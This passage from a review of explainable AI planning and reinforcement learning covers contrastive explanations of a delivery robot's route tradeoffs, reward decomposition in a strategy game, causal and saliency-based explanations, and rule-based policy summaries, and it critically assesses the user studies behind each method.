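Schmalz and Trevizan also point out a difficulty with the constant *X*. Sukkerd and colleagues state that a program can compute it quickly with an approach like Dolgov and Durfee's. But that approach was designed for problems in which future costs count for less and less, and it can fail when a robot has to reach a goal. If the robot could drive back and forth between two rooms forever, *x* has no upper limit and the calculation returns no usable value. Guessing *X* too low may rule out the best policy, and guessing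 too high can cause numerical errors. Schmalz and Trevizan propose several fixes, one of which removes the constant. The problem affects attempts to apply the method to new tasks, but it's no reason to doubt the routes in the user study.

The designer must also specify how much better the alternative should be. If any improvement counts, the program may return a route that takes 299 seconds instead of 300, and the user learns nothing from comparing two nearly identical routes. Suppose the designer requires a saving of at least a minute, so θ is 240 seconds. If the fastest route takes 250 seconds, the program has no alternative to show under a strict bound, even though the 250-second route would be informative.

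Sukkerd and colleagues therefore use a soft bound. A new variable *v* measures how far the alternative misses the target (10 seconds in this example), and the program adds a penalty for *v* to the objective it minimises. A separate strict limit stops the alternative from being slower than the robot's own plan. They leave open how to choose the target and the penalty, but suggest the target could come from the user's question.

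### Reading a price from a refusal

Once the program has an alternative, it fills in a template along these lines:

> I could [improve on these qualities by so much] by [following this other route] instead. However, this would [worsen those qualities by so much]. I decided not to do that because [the gain] is not worth [the loss].

The map shows the route. Users can learn something about the robot's weights from the last sentence and the numbers together, even though that sentence may look like the kind of empty reason that satisfies people without informing them.

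Suppose the alternative saves 300 seconds and adds 0.4 expected collisions, with no difference in intrusion. If a second is worth $1, the robot is right to reject the alternative only if a collision costs more than $300 / 0.4 = $750. A user who expects a collision to cause a scuffed bumper and a $50 repair can now see that the robot gives collisions more weight than they would. If the robot is carrying blood samples, though, a collision might cost far more than $750.

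Suppose the robot could also have avoided 0.1 expected collisions by taking 200 seconds longer, but declined. Then it treats a collision as equivalent to a delay of less than 200 / 0.1 = 2,000 seconds. This narrows the range, so the user can work out without seeing the weights that the robot equates a collision with a delay of between 750 and 2,000 seconds.

### Can people tell when the robot is wrong?

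Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether explanations help people judge if a plan suits them. They recruited 106 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave each a cost profile, a list of prices such as $1 per second of travel time, to treat as their own preferences. The participants then saw the robot's plan for a building, judged whether it was the best available option at those prices, and rated their confidence from 0 to 4.

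The robot had planned with the participant's prices in half of the scenarios and with randomly chosen weights in the other half, where a better plan existed. The control group saw the robot's route on the map with its expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. The other group also saw an explanation with one to three alternatives. The researchers excluded seven people who failed checks on whether they understood the task. The remaining 99 participants gave three answers each, for a total of 297.

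The odds of a correct answer (the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong) were 3.8 times as high with explanations, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.03 to 7.12. The fitted model puts a typical control participant's odds at about 2.1 when the robot shared their preferences, which is a probability of 2.1 / 3.1, or 68%. Multiplying those odds by 3.8 gives about 8.1, or a probability of 89%. Both the paper and Garlan's slides mistakenly describe the result as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which would make this participant's probability 258%.

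The same conversion for all four cases, for a typical participant and question, gives these approximate chances of a correct answer:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and user had the same preferences | 68% | 89% |
| Robot and user had different preferences | 44% | 75% |

So explanations raised the chance of a correct answer by a factor of 1.3 or 1.7, depending on the scenario, which is still a large effect.

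The 44% is the most worrying number in the study, since random guessing would have scored 50%. It is easier to interpret as an approval rate. Without explanations, a typical participant approved of a good plan 68% of the time and a bad one 56% of the time, so their approval was a poor guide to whether the plan was good. With explanations, the rates were 89% and 25%. Garlan describes the control group as tending to agree with the robot, and warns of overtrust. People who see only one plan and its numbers apparently assume that the robot has chosen the best plan, or can't think of a better one.

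Explanations raised participants' confidence in their answers by 0.42 points on average (95% interval 0.09 to 0.74), from a baseline of 2.83. But participants were just as confident when the robot's preferences differed from theirs as when they matched, so they couldn't use their confidence to detect a mismatch. Sukkerd and colleagues also combined correctness and confidence into a score from −4 to 4, in which confidence counts as positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one. Explanations raised this score by 1.72 points. The model's estimated average score in the misaligned scenarios was about −0.2 without explanations and 1.5 with them.

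### What the explained group had that the others didn't

The group that saw explanations received alternatives as well as reasons. Using a price list and a calculator, which the researchers allowed, participants could work out the cost of the robot's plan and of each alternative, and say no if an alternative was cheaper. The control group had to find a better route on the map unaided and estimate its collisions and intrusion. The study therefore can't separate the benefit of the explanation from the benefit of having alternatives to compare. A third group that saw the alternatives in a table, without the sentence saying which gains were "not worth" which losses, would have helped separate the two.

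If a table of three routes is enough to stop people from approving bad plans, that may be good news for a designer of delivery robots. But the result is weaker evidence that people understood why the robot had chosen its plan, because a participant could have answered every question correctly without thinking about the robot's reasons.

Some evidence also suggests that contrast is not helpful in itself. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) compared contrastive explanations of a policy with complete ones. Users generally preferred the complete explanation on at least one measure when it was no longer than the contrastive one. When the contrastive explanation was much shorter, there was no significant difference. Sukkerd and colleagues' alternatives may have worked because nobody can take in every route through a building, but three are manageable.

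With so few alternatives, though, users can't confirm that the robot's plan is the best one for them. If an alternative suits them better, they know the plan isn't best, but if none does, a better plan may still exist, because the program didn't show every Pareto-optimal policy. It also picked the alternatives using the robot's own weights for the remaining qualities. If these differ a lot from the user's, the route that would suit the user best may not be among the three. This may partly explain why participants with explanations still missed about a quarter of the bad plans.

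The assigned preferences are a more serious limitation. The researchers needed them to determine which answers were correct. But real users of a delivery robot don't usually know how much avoiding a collision is worth to them in dollars, and many would work it out only when they saw what the alternatives cost. The participants were also unusually practised, since each had completed more than 50,000 tasks on the platform and passed a test on applying a cost profile.

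Even with assigned preferences, people find this kind of problem hard once there are more options. Fouilhé and colleagues gave their 131 participants 19 goals worth different numbers of points, with 224 minimal conflicts between them. Only about one in seven participants reached the maximum of 27 points, although explanations were available. The average was 20.8 with the language-model interface and 20.5 with fixed templates, not a significant difference. Sukkerd and colleagues' participants had at most three alternatives to compare, so their results are probably weak evidence about decisions with dozens of competing goals.

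### Letting users change the question or the weights

The most obvious extension is to let users propose their own alternatives. Garlan's slides describe a version in which the user can ask why the robot doesn't do something else, such as wait for somebody to move an obstacle. Like Krarup and colleagues' system, the program makes a new plan that includes the suggested behaviour, but it also explains the tradeoff between travel time, collisions and intrusion. The slides present this version as work in progress, to be tested in the same way as the original system.

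Other users may want to know how the robot would behave if its priorities were different. Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining quality attribute tradeoffs in automated planning for self-adaptive systems*, approach the delivery robot from this side. In their small example, one route is shorter and has less clutter but runs through a private and a semi-private room, and the other avoids both. They convert each quality to a score from 0 to 1, where 0 is as bad as the worst available route:

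| | Travel time | Collisions | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the rooms | 0.147 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Avoiding the rooms | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With equal weights, the robot avoids people's offices, because that route scores 0.333 and the route through the offices scores 0.215. The route through the offices is better on two of the three qualities, but its lead on travel time is tiny and it is as bad as possible on intrusiveness. If *w* is the weight on intrusiveness and the other two qualities share the rest equally, the route through the offices scores 0.647 × (1 − *w*) / 2 and the route that avoids them scores *w*. The two scores are equal at *w* ≈ 0.24, so the robot will drive through the offices if the user gives intrusiveness less than about a quarter of the total weight.

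Nobody can do this by hand for a realistic building. Wohlrab and colleagues run the planner many times with different weights, group the resulting plans into clusters, and train a decision tree to find the choices that separate the clusters. In the delivery example, Garlan's slides show clusters with labels such as "the fast" and "the intrusiveness-avoidant", and one of the choices in the tree is whether to visit a particular location. This gives users an overview before they commit to any weights, whereas Sukkerd and colleagues explain a single plan after the robot has made it. Wohlrab and colleagues demonstrated the method on two systems and measured how much information the simplified overview loses, but that measurement doesn't show whether the overview helps people choose better weights.

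*Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) focuses on how to word the explanation. It represents two competing plans in a formal vocabulary, compares them on properties such as length and safety, and builds a narrative using only the facts on which they differ.

### Learned policies and unlisted objectives

These explanations rely on a planner with an explicit model, which can compute the best policy under any bound. A reinforcement-learning agent often has no such model, so the designer would have to train a new policy for each alternative. Reward decomposition avoids this retraining by splitting the agent's expected reward into readable parts, but it compares single actions rather than whole policies.

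When several trained policies already exist, a program can compare them directly. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gajcin, Nair and colleagues, 2021) does this for two agents that learned the same task with different weights on its objectives. Unlike optimal planners, these agents may behave differently because one is less skilled, not because their preferences differ. The method separates the two kinds of difference and explains only those that come from preferences. A robot might be slow because it gives more weight to safety or because it is bad at cornering, and in the second case it would be false to explain that the added safety is "worth" the extra time.

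Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, look for the behaviours that produce a given tradeoff. They record an agent's movements, cut the recordings into stretches of 20 steps, and group similar stretches together. They then train one copy of the agent on all the recordings and others with one group left out each time. If the copy trained without a behaviour does better on one objective and worse on another, that behaviour was probably part of the tradeoff. If it does worse on everything, it may have had too little to learn from. One of their simulated robots has to run fast while saving energy. They describe long leaps as making the robot faster but using more energy, and short strides as doing the reverse.

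The explanation then describes what the robot physically does, which might mean more to a user than expected totals. But it describes copies of the agent, so its quality depends on how closely they resemble the original. Rajapakse and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots, and they say little work exists on explaining such policies.

Every approach in this section also depends on the designer's list of objectives, which may leave out something that matters. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a submarine that trades the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. The treasures lie to the left and right of the starting point, and policies with nearly the same value and time may head in opposite directions. If the waters on one side belong to another country, the direction matters a great deal, but neither objective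 reflects it. Similarly, two of the delivery robot's routes could match on time, collisions and intrusion even though one crosses a freshly mopped floor, and an explanation in terms of those three qualities would not mention the floor.

Mone and colleagues address this by comparing behaviour directly. They record 50 runs of each policy, use a neural network to summarise the runs as points in a space where similar behaviours are close together, and flag pairs of policies that are similar in value but very different in behaviour. A person then has to decide whether the difference in each flagged pair matters, because the program has no information about preferences that nobody wrote down.

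## A game-playing agent whose rewards are shown in parts

Many reinforcement-learning agents choose actions by comparing estimates of *Q*(*s*, *a*), the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s*. If an agent in a strategy game values attacking a fort at 40 and attacking a tank at 35, its user can see which attack it prefers but not why. Reward decomposition splits each value into named parts, such as points for damaging enemies and points lost for damaging friends. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested whether seeing these parts helped people understand such an agent in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019).

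### Splitting a value into reasons

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, set out the method. The designer lists the types of reward, and the environment reports a separate reward for each type at every step. The agent learns one estimate *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) for each type *i* and chooses the action with the highest sum:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*)

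To explain why the agent prefers action *a*₁ to *a*₂, a program subtracts one set of parts from the other:

Δᵢ = *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₁) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₂)

A positive Δᵢ is a reason for *a*₁ and a negative one is a reason against it. Here are some invented differences for attacking the fort and not the tank:

| Reward type | Fort minus tank |
|---|---|
| Enemy fort destroyed | +8 |
| Enemy fort damaged | +3 |
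| Friendly fort destroyed | +1 |
| Friendly fort damaged | −5 |
| Town or city damaged | −2 |

The differences add up to 5, which is the fort's lead over the tank. Five reasons are manageable, but the reward function for the video game Dota 2 has more than ten types. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, whose main part is the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. The program finds this set by adding advantages from the largest down until their sum exceeds the total of the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages total 5 + 2 = 7, so the explanation needs only the +8 advantage in points for destroying the enemy fort.

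A second part of the explanation lists just enough disadvantages to show why the user can't drop any of the listed advantages. The program removes the smallest listed advantage and looks for the fewest disadvantages that outweigh the rest. Here the +8 is the only listed advantage, so removing it leaves nothing to outweigh. A single disadvantage is enough, and the program picks the larger one, −5. If the +8 were a +6, the explanation would need both +6 and +3 to outweigh the disadvantages, which total 7. Removing the +3 would leave 6, which only −5 and −2 together outweigh.

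### Where the parts come from

The sum makes sense only if every part describes the same future behaviour. An earlier method, HRA, trains each part as if the agent would pursue only that type of reward from then on. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried it in a small grid world with gold and treasure. When the HRA agent stood directly below the treasure, it walked into a wall until the episode ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, but the total for bumping into the wall included both prizes, because the estimate for gold assumed that the agent would fetch the gold next and the estimate for treasure assumed that it would take the treasure next.

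Their own training rule first finds the action *a*⁺ with the highest total in the next state *s*′, and then moves every part towards the value of that action:

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) → *r*ᵢ + γ *Q*ᵢ(*s*′, *a*⁺)

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward of type *i* that the agent has just received and γ is the discount on future rewards. They prove that the parts converge to the correct values when the agent stores its estimates in a table, but for neural networks they offer only experiments.

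Saulières reserves the term "post-hoc" for explanations that come after learning, so an agent that learns the parts during training doesn't quite qualify. But a designer can keep a finished policy fixed and estimate its parts afterwards. Juozapaitis and colleagues did an exact version of this in the grid world to check the learned values. Estimating the parts afterwards requires a reward that someone can still split, and a model or simulator for trying actions the policy would not choose. If the original agent never used these estimates, the result is closer to a justification than to an account of how the agent decided.

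Seeing the parts of a reward can help developers even when they reflect badly on the agent. In a simulated moon landing, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning, accounted for almost all of the agent's choices. Near the landing pad, the agent's preference depended on its speed and its distance from the pad, and the penalty for crashing had hardly any effect.

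### What 124 people understood about the agent

Anderson and colleagues recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. About 78% had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours. The researchers built a much simpler real-time strategy game, in which the agent must attack an object in one of four quadrants of a map. The agent gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses them for harm to itself or its friends. It learned six types of reward over 30,000 training games.

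Each participant attended a two-hour session and went through the same 14 decisions. At each one they saw the map, predicted the agent's target and gave a reason. Only then did they see what the agent did, together with the explanation for their group:

- The control group saw the agent's action and its effect on the score.
- The saliency group also saw highlighted maps of the properties that most affected the agent's estimates.
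- The rewards group saw bars for the parts of each action's expected return.
- The fourth group saw both the maps and the bars.

At the end, participants described in writing how the agent made decisions. The researchers marked these descriptions with a rubric that gave 25% for each of four basic ideas, such as that the agent maximises its score. They added small bonuses for extra insights and made small deductions for errors. Two researchers independently marked a fifth of the descriptions and agreed more than 80% of the time. One of them then marked the rest.

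| Comparison of description scores | Result |
|---|---|
| Both explanations against none | Higher, *p* = 0.005 |
| Everyone with reward bars against everyone without | Higher, *p* = 0.012 |
| Everyone with saliency maps against everyone without | Higher, but not significantly, *p* = 0.086 |

Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both explanations to do significantly better than the control group. But they report no direct comparison of both explanations with reward bars alone, so they haven't established that both are better. They also assigned conditions to whole sessions rather than individuals, so anything peculiar to a session could have affected several people at once.

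The rubric may also have favoured people who saw the bars. The tutorial described the bars to them as "the AI's prediction for the score it will receive in the future." Of the 46 participants who wrote that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen bars, and some of them may have been repeating the tutorial. Nine of the 13 who mentioned the agent's interest in future points had also seen bars, but that split could easily be chance if about half of all participants saw them.

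The agent predicted heavy losses from hitting friendly forts, even when it was attacking an enemy and showed no sign of ever targeting a friend. Eight participants noticed this "paranoia", and all eight had seen reward bars. The predictions came from the training algorithm, SARSA, which estimates the value of the agent's behaviour while the agent is still exploring. The agent stopped making random exploratory moves after training, but its estimates still reflected the ones that had hit friendly forts.

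The bars accurately showed the numbers behind the agent's choices, but those numbers poorly predicted what it would do. Juozapaitis and colleagues criticise SARSA for this reason. The bars would have revealed a bug to a developer but misled a user who read them as a forecast.

### Predicting the next attack

Explanations gave participants no such clear advantage in predicting the agent's decisions. Accuracy varied greatly between decisions, and no group improved over time. At four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly, so explanations could add little. At three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. In one of these, a control participant predicted correctly by assuming that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some people with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen.

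Every group had trouble predicting some of the agent's choices. At one decision, 77% of participants predicted wrongly, many because they expected the agent to attack an enemy tank that was threatening a friend. It attacked an enemy fort elsewhere, which was worth more points. About two thirds of the few who predicted correctly had seen reward bars. But at another decision, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong. The agent's own health was an important factor in that decision, and the saliency maps gave a better idea of how much it mattered.

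Anderson and colleagues don't report an overall test of prediction accuracy, because they think pooling such different situations would cancel out the effects. That is reasonable, but it leaves 14 small comparisons, some of which will look interesting by chance. The safest reading is that explanations helped people describe the agent's general approach but didn't reliably help them predict its next move.

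The amount of information was probably part of the problem. With six types of reward for each of four attacks, there were 24 bars to read, plus any saliency maps. At every decision, seeing both explanations delayed people by more than the sum of the delays from each explanation alone. People who saw both also ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. A minimal sufficient explanation might have helped by cutting most of the bars, but the experiment didn't test one.

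### Explaining an action by its consequences

Reward bars show users how much an agent expects to gain from an action but not how the action leads to the gain. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) use a causal graph to show the steps in between. Their agent plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, where it builds supply depots and barracks to train units and uses the units to destroy the enemy.

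A person draws arrows between the game's variables and labels each arrow with the action that makes it hold. For example, the arrow from the number of workers to the number of supply depots is labeled with the action of building a depot. During training, the program uses the agent's experience to fit an equation for each arrow. To answer a "why" question, the program follows the arrows from the action to the goals and keeps only the first and last links of the chain.

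To answer a "why not" question, the program compares two chains. Suppose the agent builds a supply depot and the user asks why it didn't build barracks. The agent has one depot, and according to the equations, barracks would be the better choice if it had three. The program leaves out what the two cases share and answers that the agent acted to get more supply depots, with the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

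However, the graph describes the game, not the neural network that chose the action. The explanation assumes that the agent acts to reach the goals in the graph. Madumal and colleagues checked this assumption indirectly by using the equations to predict the agent's next action. The predictions were right up to 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, but only about 57% of the time for a simulated walking robot whose actions vary continuously.

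They then recruited 120 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them evenly into four groups. Participants watched five clips of the game, and those in the three groups with explanations could ask "why" and "why not" questions. Everyone then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, scoring 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
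|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Variables that the action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The simpler causal explanation did significantly better than no explanation (*p* = 0.006) and than the list of variables (*p* = 0.034). The more detailed one did not do significantly better than either. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8, so these scores overstate how well people predicted. When Madumal and colleagues gave no points for that answer, the averages equaled about 5.5 correct predictions out of 8 with the causal explanation and 4.2 with no explanation.

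This is still better evidence about prediction than Anderson and colleagues found for reward bars. One possible reason is that half the test clips involved causal chains that participants had already seen, with different numbers. Participants did slightly worse on the other half, where they had to combine chains. People given causal explanations predicted better than the other groups but didn't rate their own understanding significantly higher. Their trust in the agent didn't rise significantly either, although Madumal and colleagues concede that their agent may not have been a trustworthy player.

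The method is limited by the need to draw the graph by hand. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) also object, in *CausalXRL*, that labelling arrows with actions is uninformative when an agent controls many units. If a unit can only attack, an arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base adds little to what users can see by watching. *CausalXRL* drops the action labels and uses recorded games to estimate which quantities affect which others, such as whether having more barracks leads to more heavy units. Experts still have to choose the quantities. The experts who took part in an exploratory study found the system useful for inspecting strategies, but this doesn't show whether ordinary users would predict any better.

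Van der Waa and colleagues avoid the need for a causal graph by simulating what would happen. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences*, they turn the user's question into a foil policy by adding a bonus *Q*_I to the agent's own estimates *Q*_t:

*Q*_f(*s*, *a*) = *Q*_t(*s*, *a*) + *Q*_I(*s*, *a*)

Suppose the agent values going up at 10 and going right at 7, and the user asks why it doesn't go right. Adding a bonus of more than 3 to going right makes the foil policy go right. The bonus shrinks with distance *d* from the current state, in proportion to exp(−(*d*/σ)²), so the foil policy follows the user's suggestion nearby and gradually returns to the agent's usual behaviour. A larger σ makes it follow the suggestion for longer.

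A program then simulates both policies, uses classifiers to translate the results into terms such as "in the forest" or "next to the monster", and reports the consequences that only the agent's policy would have. If nobody has written down how actions change the environment, the program has to learn that too.

The simplest version follows only the most likely outcome of each action, which can hide the reason for a decision. The office robot, for example, probably won't jam in the gap, so under this version the direct route would look better than the detour. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that a program could also work out the full range of outcomes, which would better suit any agent that avoids unlikely accidents.

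The researchers showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for an agent in a small grid world and asked which one better helped them understand the agent. People favoured explanations that gave ample information and those that covered the whole policy. The researchers acknowledge that explanations of single actions may have seemed trivial because the agent's next move was usually obvious in the simple grid.

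### What saliency maps can support

Anderson and colleagues described saliency maps to participants as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". The comparison is easy to understand, but it invites people to infer what the agent is trying to do from what the map highlights. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that researchers often make the same inference. They collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence.

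Atrey and colleagues tested three claims of this kind by changing the game and checking whether the saliency changed as each claim implied. The best-known claim concerns Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy rows of bricks. A saliency map may highlight a tunnel through the bricks, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel should remain salient wherever it is. But the highlighting weakened when the researchers moved the bricks to one side and strengthened when they moved them to the other. The highlighting seemed to depend heavily on the tunnel's location, not just on the presence of a tunnel.

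Their other two tests used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. Saliency maps often highlighted the on-screen score as strongly as the player, so the agent may have been using the score as a guide. Changing the displayed score did make the agent play worse, by an amount that depended on the change, but the saliency of the score stayed much the same. The maps therefore can't explain the differences in how well the agent played.

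The last claim was that enemies become more salient as they get closer, because the agent has learned to avoid them. But moving the enemies had almost no effect on their saliency, with correlations between −0.063 and 0.039. An onlooker could easily have imagined the claimed pattern, since a human player would worry about a nearby enemy.

All these tests used one type of agent and two games, so they don't prove that saliency maps are always misleading. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses and then testing them by intervening. Anderson and colleagues' maps are somewhat better than most, because they measure how the agent's estimates respond to meaningful changes, such as turning a friend into an enemy. Many saliency methods blur or mask patches of pixels, which may produce images unlike anything the agent saw in training. But even a good map of what affects an estimate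 doesn't show users what the agent is trying to achieve.

User tests give little reason to rely on saliency maps alone. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted a Pac-Man agent's behaviour equally well from object saliency maps and from plain screenshots. In Towers and colleagues' Ms. Pacman experiment, saliency maps ranked last of the four explanations.

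### How the older results have held up

Towers and colleagues' description of expected rewards did better than their saliency map, which fits Anderson and colleagues' stronger result for reward bars. But it doesn't replicate that result, because the description didn't split the rewards by type, and information about rewards is naturally suited to the task of identifying an agent's goal.

Other work gives some support to combining explanations. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study of a highway-driving agent in which reward decomposition and simulated outcomes of alternative actions complemented each other. That seems a more natural pair than bars and saliency maps, because the simulations show what would happen and the reward decomposition shows how much the agent values it. The study also suggests that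 Anderson and colleagues were right to expect different explanations to have different strengths, even if their own data can't establish which combination is best.

Like Madumal and colleagues' study, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found that explanations can improve people's predictions. It tested explanations of how several agents depend on each other to complete tasks. For "why not" questions, participants saw a failed task and the conditions it had violated, then predicted what would happen on a different map. They answered more questions correctly with these explanations than with a baseline that described each agent's behaviour separately, and they rated the explanations more highly.

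Other recent work uses interventions, as Atrey and colleagues demanded. *D'BEAST* (2026) explains a driving agent's choice by citing bad experiences in its training record. To test an explanation, the researchers remove those experiences and check whether the agent now chooses the foil. As a control, they separately remove the same number of unrelated bad experiences, which should leave the decision unchanged. This kind of test can show that an explanation has found a real cause, but not that a user would understand it.

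The most relevant test of reward bars may be whether they help someone repair an agent, since only people who had seen the bars noticed the paranoia. Rachum and colleagues propose to measure this by giving a language model a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method, letting it investigate and change the agent, and then scoring the repaired agent. A control condition with no explanation would show how much the language model can fix on its own. They have published the design but no results yet, and they acknowledge that an explanation that helps a language model find a bug may not help a person.

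## Answering questions about a learned policy with logical rules

Someone who works beside a robot every day may want a general rule for its behaviour rather than an explanation of a single choice. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) describes a system that lets robots answer questions such as "When do you do X?", "Why didn't you do X?" and "What do you do when Y?" The system collects the states in which the policy takes an action, describes them with yes-or-no predicates such as "battery low", and reduces the description to a short logical formula. It needs only the action the policy takes in each state, so it works for hand-written controllers, policies stored in a table and neural networks.

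### Reducing six states to a rule

Suppose a delivery robot has learned its policy by trial and error, and we have recorded its choices in six invented states:

| State | Battery low | Parcel on board | Lights off | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | charge |
| 2 | yes | no | no | charge |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | charge |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | deliver |
| 5 | no | yes | no | deliver |
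| 6 | no | no | no | wait |

The user asks, "When do you go to the charger?" If we write 1 for yes and 0 for no, the robot charges in states 101, 100 and 111, and does something else in 110, 010 and 000. The Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a standard way to simplify logical formulas, then takes two steps:

1. It merges strings that differ in a single digit and puts a dash in that place. 101 and 100 become 10–, which means "battery low and no parcel". 101 and 111 become 1–1, which means "battery low and lights off".
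2. It picks the fewest patterns that cover all the charging states. Only 10– covers state 2 and only 1–1 covers state 3, so the rule needs both.

A template turns the result into a sentence: "I go to the charger when my battery is low and I have no parcel, or when my battery is low and the lights are off."

To answer a "why not" question, the program finds the conditions that a state fails to meet. In state 4, the battery is low but the robot delivers its parcel. The state doesn't match the first pattern because the robot is carrying a parcel, and it doesn't match the second because the lights are on, so the program gives those two facts as the answer. For "What do you do when your battery is low?", the program selects states 1 to 4 and reports that the robot charges in three of them and delivers in the other.

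The six states leave out two combinations, 001 and 011, in which the lights are off but the battery is fine. So far we have assumed the robot wouldn't charge in them. The algorithm can instead count each unseen combination as charging or not charging, whichever gives the shorter formula. Then 001, 011, 101 and 111 merge into ––1, and the rule becomes "lights off, or battery low and no parcel". This rule is one condition shorter, but it predicts that the robot will go to the charger in the dark even when its battery is fine, which has never been observed.

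Even a rule that fits every state describes only when the policy chooses an action, not necessarily why. The robot may have learned that there is no point in delivering parcels after everyone has gone home, when the lights happen to be off. If so, leaving the lights on overnight won't get any more parcels delivered. The program couldn't have found the better rule, because nobody gave it a predicate for "office empty". Atrey and colleagues found the same weakness in saliency maps, and the remedy is the same: to intervene, in this case by switching on the lights and seeing what the robot does. A rule about when a robot chooses an action also differs from a precondition, which explains why an action would fail.

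Knowing where a robot takes an action may be enough to find faults. Hayes and Shah present their system partly as a way for non-experts to diagnose a robot's faults. For example, someone who expected deliveries at night would immediately notice the condition about the lights.

### Teams of robots without a shared clock

A central policy that controls several robots is in effect one agent, so the method needs little change. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) deals with teams in which each robot follows its own policy, sees only nearby squares of the map, and records only its own actions. The records have no common clock, so if robot 1 removed an obstacle and robot 2 put out a fire at the other end of the building, the records don't show which happened first. The paper's method assumes that robots that share a task finish it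 at the same moment, so shared tasks are the only points at which two records can be matched in time.

The program therefore summarises an episode as a partial order, in which some pairs of tasks have a known order and others don't. Here are three invented records from a rescue mission:

- Robot 1: obstacle, victim
- Robot 2: fire, victim, stairs
- Robot 3: obstacle, stairs

The program goes through each record in turn. It creates a node for every new task, adds the robot's name if the node already exists, and draws an arrow from the robot's previous task to this one. Finally, it deletes any arrow that the others make redundant. Robot 3's arrow from the obstacle to the stairs goes, because the path from obstacle to victim to stairs already implies that order. The result is a Hasse diagram, which for this mission contains the following information:

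| Task | Robots | Comes directly after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the obstacle | 1 and 3 | (start) |
| Fight the fire | 2 | (start) |
| Rescue the victim | 1 and 2 | obstacle, fire |
| Check the stairs | 2 and 3 | victim |

Boggess and colleagues prove that such a diagram is consistent with every robot's own record of the episode and that each full record can be read from some path through the diagram. The diagram does not specify the order of the obstacle and the fire.

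The program builds diagrams for many simulated episodes and applies the Quine-McCluskey algorithm to their nodes. The predicates are facts such as "the fire is out" or "robot 2 took part". For a "when" question, the program separates the nodes in which the named robots complete the task from all other nodes. The answer uses "must" for a condition whose order is known and "may" for one whose order is unknown. In the mission above, if a user asks when robots 1 and 2 rescue the victim, the answer is that the team must first remove the obstacle and fight the fire. If the user asks when robots 1 and 3 remove the obstacle, the answer is that the team *may* need to fight the fire first.

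For a "why not" question, the user describes a situation in which the task didn't happen, and the program looks for the smallest difference between that situation and the successful cases. For example, if the team has removed the obstacle but not fought the fire, the missing condition for the rescue is fighting the fire. For a "what" question, the program lists the tasks that come directly after the one in question as certain and the tasks with no known order as possible. In the same scenario, after removing the obstacle, the robots will rescue the victim and may fight the fire.

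Users can easily read too much into "must" and "may." "May" can mean that one task depends on another or only that their order is unknown. For example, robots 1 and 3 might remove the obstacle whether or not anything is burning. "Must" has the same problem as the rule about the lights. Robot 2 happened to fight the fire before it rescued the victim, and if it does so in every simulated episode, the program will report a habit as a requirement. "Certain" is also too strong for the "what" questions, because the published algorithm pools the tasks that came next across all episodes. A task that came next in only one of 100 episodes would still be on the certain list.

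The explanations can get very long when a team has many tasks. Boggess and colleagues counted the conditions in their answers to "when" questions for four simulated tasks. They compared these with a baseline that applies Hayes and Shah's method to each robot separately and combines the results:

| Task | Certain conditions | Possible conditions | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue (9 robots, 7 tasks) | 9 | 2 | 54 |
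| Foraging (9 robots, 9 tasks) | 13 | 11 | 104 |
| Warehouse (4 robots, 19 tasks) | 0 | 153 | 267 |
| Opening doors for each other (7 robots, 6 tasks) | 8 | 3 | 20 |

An operator can read eleven conditions but will not read a list of 153 things that may need to happen first. Boggess and colleagues attribute the uncertainty in the warehouse to how independently of one another its robots time their actions.

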